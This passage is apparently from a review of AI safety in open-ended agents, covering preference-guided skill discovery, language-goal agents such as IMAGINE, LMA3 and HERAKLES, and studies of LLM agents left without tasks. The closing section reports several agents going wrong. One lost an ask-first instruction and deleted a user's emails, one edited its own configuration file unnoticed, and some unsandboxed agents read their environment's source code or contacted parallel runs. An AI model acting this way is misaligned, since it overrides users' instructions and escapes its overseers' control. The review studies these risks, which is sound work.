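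COLLIE needed 40 labelled segments of 20 steps each for most tasks and 100 for tasks with camera images. It chooses segments far from those already labelled, so that the labels cover more of the environment. With ten labels, its score on the northern-quarter task fell from 1,333 to 801 and varied much more between runs. In one task, people labelled drawings of the robot's path, and the average score was 361, compared with 362 for simulated labels. Their instructions described the safe area, so the test shows that they could apply a known rule, but not how well they would recognise a danger that nobody had mentioned.

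Other researchers are trying different kinds of input. In *Leveraging Human Feedback for Semantically-Relevant Skill Discovery* (2026), people label types of behaviour, such as running or jumping. Yang uses scores from a foundation model, a large model already trained on broad data, to give desirable states more weight. The cheetah robot then learned to avoid rolling and flipping.

People can judge only behaviour the agent has already shown, so their preferences do not prevent the first accident. HaSD trains on diversity alone for the first 30,000 steps in the circular room, because early behaviour is too incoherent to compare. COLLIE phases in its labels over the first fifth of training. A robot in a real home might break several vases before the preferences took effect.

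### The cost in coverage

Preferences can keep an agent from practicing harmful behavior, but the agent may also stop reaching some safe states. Luan and colleagues divided the floor into cells and reported the average share of visited cells that were safe, along with the average number of safe cells visited minus unsafe ones. Together, these averages give a rough estimate of how many safe cells each agent reached.

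| Where the four-legged robot was safe | Share of visited cells that were safe: METRA | COLLIE | Estimated safe cells reached: METRA | COLLIE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In the northern quarter | 20.4% | 96.9% | 490 | 1,380 |
| Inside a circle | 23.9% | 80.9% | 570 | 470 |
| Anywhere except in four holes | 74.7% | 90.6% | 1,780 | 1,280 |

In the northern quarter, COLLIE reached far more safe cells because it stopped practicing elsewhere, but in the task with four holes, it reached over 25% fewer safe cells than METRA. A high safe share can also be misleading if coverage isn't considered. DIAYN had a perfect share in that task only because it hardly moved and reached about four cells.

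Many of the missing cells lay directly behind the holes. Once the robot has passed a hole, METRA's reward for distance favours continuing straight ahead over turning into the space behind it. Neither writing the weights by hand nor increasing the skill vector from two numbers to four removed these gaps. Luan and colleagues suggest adding a separate reward for exploration. Without one, the robot might never learn to reach some safe places where a user wants to send it.

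The order in which an agent learns diversity and preferences also affects its safety and coverage. In Hussonnois and colleagues' circular room, a method that first satisfied the preferences and then looked for variety had a safety cost of 3.86, against HaSD's 6.7, but it reached only 68.9% of the goals. Preferences do not always reduce coverage, though. When the preference was for moving a box far from its starting point, HaSD's agents moved the box to more places than LSD's with all five types of robot.

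A variant of HaSD makes α an input to the policy, so the user can choose the balance between safety and coverage after training. Higher values produce safer skills that cover less of the room. But at α = 0 the agent ignores the hazards almost as much as LSD does, so the policy retains unsafe behaviour that anyone who can change α can bring back. Hussonnois and colleagues also warn that training with a negative α can produce skills contrary to what people want.

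### Limits that different users share

One person's preferences combine safety with personal aims. Lin and Brown (2026), in *Implicit Safety Alignment from Crowd Preferences*, try to separate the two by learning from many people. One user may want the robot at the door and another may want it at the window, but neither wants it to hit the vase. Lin and Brown write the reward behind each user's choices as

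r(s, a, user) = r_user(s, a) + r_shared(s, a),

where the shared part is a penalty of −K for unsafe actions and zero otherwise.

An encoder turns a set of 16 comparisons from one user into a vector representing what that user wants. A low-level policy learns to behave accordingly for each vector. For a new task, a higher-level policy chooses among these vectors at every step and receives only the task reward. If every low-level behaviour avoids the vase, a combination of them should too. Lin and Brown prove this when each low-level policy is optimal, the preference data are unlimited, and K is more than twice the product of the trajectory length and the largest user-specific reward. In one of their environments, comparisons cover 64 steps and the user-specific reward is at most 1, so K would have to exceed 128. The experiments used K = 10, so the guarantee does not cover them.

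The method still worked well in six simulated environments. In some, a ball had to avoid hazards or walls, and in the others, three kinds of robot had to stay within a speed limit. The table scales task reward so that an agent given the true safety rules scores 1, and scales safety cost so that an agent given only the task reward scores 1.

| Agent | Task reward | Safety cost |
|---|---|---|
| Task reward only | 1.46 | 1.00 |
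| Task reward plus one reward learned from all users | 0.82 | 0.05 |
| Combination of learned behaviours, two versions | 0.92 and 0.93 | 0.02 and 0.03 |

A single reward learned from all users is also skewed toward the majority's aims. When one type of user supplied ten times as much data as each other type, performance fell by at least 0.1 with the single reward and by less than 0.02 with the combined behaviours.

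This required far more input than HaSD or COLLIE. Programs simulated two or four types of users and labelled 80,000 comparisons for each type, in 5,000 sets of 16. Some of the recorded behaviour came from agents trained without any safety reward, so someone still had to let an agent behave unsafely, at least in simulation.

The method also assumes that users agree about what is unsafe and express it accurately. When Lin and Brown flipped some labels at random, safety worsened while the task reward hardly changed. Someone who checked only whether the robot reached the door would not notice that it had become less safe around the vase.

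## Agents that write their own goals in language

An agent that takes its goals from a variational autoencoder or a buffer of past images mostly practises outcomes like those it has already seen. Skew-Fit can favour the rarest of these, but it cannot favour one that has never happened. Sentences are easier to recombine. Someone who understands "grasp the tree" and "grow the lion" also understands "grow the tree", even without having seen a tree grow. The discrete codes of Islam and colleagues allow similar recombinations, but their parts may mean nothing to a person. Goals in plain language therefore seem both to take the agent beyond its past experience and to be readable by people.

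### Recombining known sentences

The first agent to explore in this way was IMAGINE, which Colas, Karch and colleagues (2020) introduced in *Language as a Cognitive Tool to Imagine Goals in Curiosity-Driven Exploration*. It moves around a simulated two-dimensional world that contains three objects at a time, drawn from 32 types such as dogs, cactuses and sofas. It can grasp objects, and it can make animals grow by bringing them food or water, and plants by bringing them water only. The agent receives each object's type, colour, size and position as numbers, so it does not have to learn from pixels.

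A program acts as a caregiver. The agent starts each episode by choosing a sentence as its goal, and the program sets out the objects needed for that goal along with some others. At the end, the program describes what the agent has achieved, for example "grasp red cat". The program's grammar covers 256 achievable goals, but its descriptions never include the ones that the researchers hold back for testing.

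The agent uses these descriptions to learn an encoder, which turns a sentence into a goal embedding of 100 numbers, and a goal-achievement function, which outputs yes or no. Sentences that the caregiver used for a state serve as positive examples, and the other known sentences serve as negative ones. The agent can then reward itself for goals that nobody has described to it. An autotelic agent has to learn four things besides its policy. IMAGINE learns two of them, the embedding and the achievement function, and extends the third, the goal space, by itself. The fourth, the goal distribution, is fixed so that half of the goals are sentences the agent has heard and half are sentences it has invented.

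To invent a goal, the agent looks for two known sentences that differ in one word, such as "grasp red lion" and "grow red lion". It then treats "grasp" and "grow" as interchangeable, so it can turn "grasp green tree" into "grow green tree". The same rule also produces impossible goals, such as "grow red lamp". Only about 45% of the invented goals are achievable, but inventing goals raised success on the held-back test goals from 51% to 76%. The gain depended on a policy that processed every object with the same network. With a policy that processed the whole scene at once, success stayed below 20% with or without invented goals.

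NeurIPS accepted the paper, but its meta-review (2020) called the environment quite simplistic and recommended a task with a richer grammar. *Towards Teachable Autotelic Agents* (2021) also acknowledges that IMAGINE learns only simplified, pattern-based sentences. But this simplicity makes the agent's possible goals easy to know in advance. The agent can only swap words between sentences it has heard, so Colas and colleagues could list every goal it could imagine.

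### Goals from a language model

In *Augmenting Autotelic Agents with Large Language Models*, Colas, Teodorescu and colleagues (2023) replaced both the caregiver and the word-swapping rule with ChatGPT. Their agent, LMA3, acts in a text-only kitchen in 25-step episodes. After each episode, ChatGPT describes what the agent achieved and judges whether it reached particular goals. After 4,000 episodes, ChatGPT also starts proposing new goals, each a sequence of two to four things the agent can already do. For example, ChatGPT might ask the agent to fry a potato, roast an apple and put both on a dining chair.

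In 10,000 episodes, LMA3 collected about 9,000 different goal descriptions, including "put a yellow ingredient in the kitchen cupboard" and "waste food". The researchers had also written 69 goals that the agent never saw, and its stored action sequences contained solutions for 98% of them. But the number of descriptions overstates the variety, because the complex goals that ChatGPT proposed were nearly all recipes. People could influence the goals without retraining anything. Replacing 11 simple examples in ChatGPT's instructions with more elaborate ones led to a lasting increase in diversity.

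A language model can also write a goal as a program that computes the reward. *Autotelic LLM-based exploration for goal-conditioned RL* takes this approach and asks the model to consider how difficult and learnable each goal is. In preliminary experiments, a larger share of its goals were learnable than of those generated by an adapted version of OMNI-EPIC, an earlier method. Code is harder for most people to read than a sentence, but it is less ambiguous because the same program describes the goal and determines whether the agent has achieved it.

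With thousands of possible goals, the agent also needs a way to choose among them. Learning progress is a good guide, but measuring it separately for each goal would take far too many attempts. Gaven, Carta and colleagues (2025), in *MAGELLAN*, train a language model to predict the agent's success rate C(g) from the text of the goal g. They keep earlier versions of this predictor and estimate the learning progress as

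|C_now(g) − C_earlier(g)|.

A rise in the predicted success rate from 35% to 60% and a fall from 60% to 35% both give 0.25, because forgetting also counts, as in GRIMGEP. Most of the time, the agent picks each goal with probability proportional to this number. Because the language model represents similar sentences in similar ways, practising one goal also updates the predictions for related goals the agent has never tried. In a text-based test world, MAGELLAN's agent mastered all the goals, while earlier methods failed unless experts had grouped the goals.

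### HERAKLES

Long tasks remain difficult even with well-chosen goals. Carta, Gaven and colleagues (2025), in *HERAKLES*, combine a language model that chooses subgoals with a much smaller network that carries them out. The language model has about 7 billion parameters and reads a description of the scene, while the small network has 2 million and sees the image. They tested this agent in the survival game Crafter, with 17 goals such as collecting wood and making a pickaxe. Training works as follows:

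1. MAGELLAN picks a goal, such as "make wood pickaxe".
2. A competence estimator predicts how likely the small network is to achieve each of the possible subgoals from the current situation. A subgoal with a predicted success rate of 80% has an 80% chance of appearing on the menu. Even hopeless subgoals keep a small chance, since the agent would otherwise never practise them.
3. The language model picks a subgoal from the menu, such as "collect wood".
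4. The small network pursues this subgoal until it succeeds or runs out of steps. The language model then picks the next one from a new menu.
5. The language model learns from the sequence of its choices. The small network learns from each part of the episode with its subgoal as the label, and from the whole episode with "make wood pickaxe" as the label.

The last step turns a plan into a skill. At the start of training, the menu contains only elementary actions. Once the small network can make a pickaxe by itself, "make wood pickaxe" appears on the menu as a single choice, and the language model can use it as a step towards something harder.

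Carta and colleagues compared HERAKLES with three other agents. FuN sets subgoals in a learned embedding, BOSS uses an untrained language model to combine skills it has learned from demonstrations, and POAD trains a language model to choose elementary actions directly. All three progressed faster at first but levelled off after the easy goals, while HERAKLES kept improving over 250,000 steps. The table gives average success rates over five runs.

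| Goal | HERAKLES | FuN | BOSS | POAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collect wood (practised) | 92% | 73% | 88% | 80% |
| Collect 4 woods (new) | 91% | 8% | 55% | 7% |
| Make wood pickaxe (practised) | 47% | 11% | 37% | 75% |
| Make wood sword (new) | 40% | 0% | 33% | 0% |

POAD was much better at making the pickaxe, but it never made the sword, which requires the same preparation and a different final action. HERAKLES could reuse what it had learned, although its success with the sword varied widely between runs.

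A person can read the list of goals and the language model's choices while the agent is running. The range of goals is also known from the start, but only because people supplied all 17 goals and their rewards. Carta and colleagues assume that some other system has already generated the goals, and they leave combining that system with theirs to future work.

### Language-model agents without a task

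The argument that explicit goals make an agent predictable had as its third premise that people know the range of goals the agent may set itself. This range is hardest to know when a language model can propose any goal it can put into words. Three studies have looked at what such agents do without a task, but none tested whether people could predict the agents' goals beforehand.

In *What Do LLM Agents Do When Left Alone?*, Szeider (2025) ran six models three times each, for ten cycles of thinking and acting. Szeider told them they had no task and could do what they wanted, but they could act only by storing notes and writing to a human operator. In seven runs, the agent set up a project, such as designing an algorithm. In four, it ran experiments on its own thinking, and in seven it philosophised about its own nature. GPT-5 and o3 always chose projects, Claude Opus 4.1 always chose philosophy,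 and Grok 4 did something different each time.

Knowing which model is running therefore makes the kind of activity much easier to predict. In these 18 runs, it reduces the uncertainty about the pattern from 1.54 bits to 0.57, though this probably overstates the benefit because there were only three runs per model. A model that chose projects 70% of the time would still choose them in all three runs about a third of the time. The patterns are also too broad to predict the details of what an agent will do. One o3 agent with the "project" pattern began by reading about ant colonies and ended up debugging an algorithm with "negative pheromones".

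Asking the agent what it will do next may not help either. One Gemini agent predicted that it would start its next cycle by writing to the operator, but it started by reading its own notes.

In *LLM Agents Beyond Utility*, Nachkov, Wang and Van Gool (2025) gave a much smaller model, Qwen3-4B, an explicit step for proposing its own task. Left alone, the agent wrote a calculator, a password generator, a leap-year checker and several programs that test for special kinds of numbers. These tasks are common in training data, so someone who knew the data might have predicted them. But the agent's choices also depended on details of the instructions and on what it had written down. If it did not record a finished task, it often proposed the same one again. When a user asked for more novel tasks, the agent adjusted its next proposal, but it did not store the request and soon lost it. The study gives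 no frequencies, so we cannot tell from it how accurately someone could predict the agent's goals.

In a longer experiment, reported in *Is this machine playing?*, Cloos, Norelli and colleagues (2026) placed 13 identical agents, all using Claude Opus 4.7, on separate copies of a simulated island with hills, twelve cubes, a rock and a ring. Each agent had 30 hours and no task. The island and the agent's working context reset every hour, and only the agent's files remained. The agents built towers, climbed hills, laid out patterns, invented sports and tested the island's physics.

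Many runs included the same activities, but each agent's history was different. Eight agents reached the island's highest point, while agent 12 never climbed onto any raised platform but drew a figure on the ground in 25 consecutive sessions. Five agents without the file that described them as curious and easily bored showed a similar range of activities. Agents using GPT-5.5 or Kimi K2.6 did much less, even though they had the file. As in Szeider's study, the choice of model seems to matter a great deal.

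At the start of each session, Agent 12 looked through its list of earlier figures and chose a new one to draw. Someone who had read the list could have predicted that the agent would draw again and ruled out every figure on the list, but could not have known whether the next one would be a butterfly or a sailboat.

After the 30 hours, the researchers tested the agents and a group of newcomers on four goals the agents had not seen. The experienced agents put an average of 10.3 objects on the highest point, compared with 3.5 for the newcomers. Eight of the 13 experienced agents built more than two five-block towers, compared with 2 of the 13 newcomers. The researchers set these goals, so the tests measure what the agents had learned to do, not which goals they would choose.

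The researchers also edited the agents' written memories. The island has enough cubes for two five-block towers, but throwing the rock hard enough produces more cubes. When the researchers deleted every mention of this trick from one agent's files, it built two towers instead of six, and its scores on the other three goals did not change. Another agent built taller towers after they deleted its mistaken note that it could not stack blocks reliably by placing them. These edits worked much more cleanly than many edits to a network's activations, though one had a side effect. Without its notes on throwing while jumping, an agent took 19 minutes instead of one minute to land a block on the highest point, but it put more objects there in a separate test.

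Again, the experimenters had set the goals. To test whether memory also determines which goals an agent chooses, they could edit its files and then let it act without assigning it a goal. Agent 12 would be a good candidate because its notes wrongly describe climbing as a dead end. If it started to climb after someone deleted this claim, its memory would help explain its choice of goals as well as its abilities.

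### One sentence, two standards of success

A person who can read an agent's next goal may still not know what the agent will do. Suppose an agent has learned the word "grow" only from animals, which grow when given either food or water. Two achievement functions fit all of its examples. One returns 1 if the living thing has become bigger, and the other returns 1 if the agent has brought it food or water. The agent then sets itself the goal "grow red cactus" and brings the cactus food. The cactus needs water, so it doesn't grow, and the first function returns 0 while the second returns 1. An agent trained with the first function would learn to bring water, but one trained with the second could keep bringing food.

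IMAGINE was in a similar situation, because its caregiver never told it that plants could grow. At first, the agent brought them food and water equally often. Its learned achievement function rewarded only water, so the agent increasingly brought water once it started to practise goals about growing plants, even though the wording of those goals had not changed.

A language model can also misjudge success. When Colas and colleagues compared ChatGPT's judgments with human labels for 100 of LMA3's trajectories, ChatGPT had accepted 9% of the failures and rejected 9% of the successes. If an agent achieves a goal in only 10% of its attempts, these error rates would lead ChatGPT to accept 9.1% of all attempts correctly and 8.1% wrongly, so nearly half of the accepted attempts would be failures. LMA3 keeps only the shortest action sequence for each goal, so a false success with fewer steps could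 replace a real solution.

Agents can also change their own standards. One of the agents on the island reported a "50-cycle juggling marathon", then checked the timing and found that it had picked the cubes up again before they could fly. It cancelled the record and tried again under stricter rules. Even with the right standard, a policy may not act on the sentence it receives, as when robots carried out a familiar task instead of the one in their instructions.

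### Does novelty make an agent unpredictable?

Sheth, Wehner and colleagues (2026) argue in *Safety Must Precede the Deployment of Open-Ended AI Agents* that no amount of observation can make some agents fully predictable. Their argument concerns *open-ended* systems, which keep producing things that are new to an observer but that the observer can learn to understand. Let A(t) be what the system produces at time t, M(t) the observer's predictions after watching until then, and L the prediction error. The system is novel if for every t < t′ there is a later time t* with

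E[L(M(t), A(t′))] < E[L(M(t), A(t*))].

If the observer stops learning at time t, the system will always produce something even harder to predict later. An observer who keeps watching gets better at predicting, but can never stop watching. Sheth and colleagues conclude that unpredictability is a structural part of open-endedness. Whatever people certify as safe today may be of little help in predicting what the system will produce next year.

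The conclusion follows almost directly from the definition, so the dispute is about which agents meet the definition. Ten cycles or thirty hours cannot show that an agent will never run out of novelty, and Nachkov and colleagues' agent often repeated itself. Sheth and colleagues themselves place current agents on a continuum between static and fully open-ended systems.

People can also keep an agent from satisfying the definition by limiting its goal language. If HERAKLES can choose only among 17 goals, an observer who considers them equally likely has a prediction error of log₂ 17, or about 4.1 bits, for every choice. This error doesn't grow as the agent makes more choices, so the goals never become harder for this observer to predict. But an agent with a limited goal language can still find unexpected ways to reach its goals. Six of the agents on the island discovered that throwing a block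 in mid-jump sends it much higher, which the island's designers had not known.

A filter on proposals is less restrictive, since the agent can still invent goals and a person or another model rejects the dangerous ones. Sheth and colleagues discuss related measures, such as keeping exploration close to known safe behaviour, limiting how much can change between steps, and having language models check proposals against fixed rules. They do not regard these as complete solutions and expect greater safety to reduce speed or novelty somewhat.

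The more goals a filter has to check, the more likely it is to miss a harmful one. Suppose 1% of LMA3's 9,000 goals were harmful and a filter caught 99% of those. If the filter's mistakes were independent, the chance that at least one of the 90 harmful goals got through would be about 60%. The filter would also have to check each goal's achievement function as well as its sentence, since "grow red cactus" can reward different behaviour under different achievement functions.

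A restriction also has to be kept where the agent can't lose or change it. Sheth and colleagues describe an agent that was supposed to ask before acting on a user's emails. When its working memory filled up, the software condensed the contents and lost this instruction, and the agent started deleting emails. Another agent added new instructions to its own configuration file, and nobody noticed the resulting change in behaviour for two weeks. In early runs by Cloos and colleagues without a sandbox, some agents read the source code of their island, and others found parallel runs and began to interact with them. The researchers then limited each agent's access to its own files and its own island.
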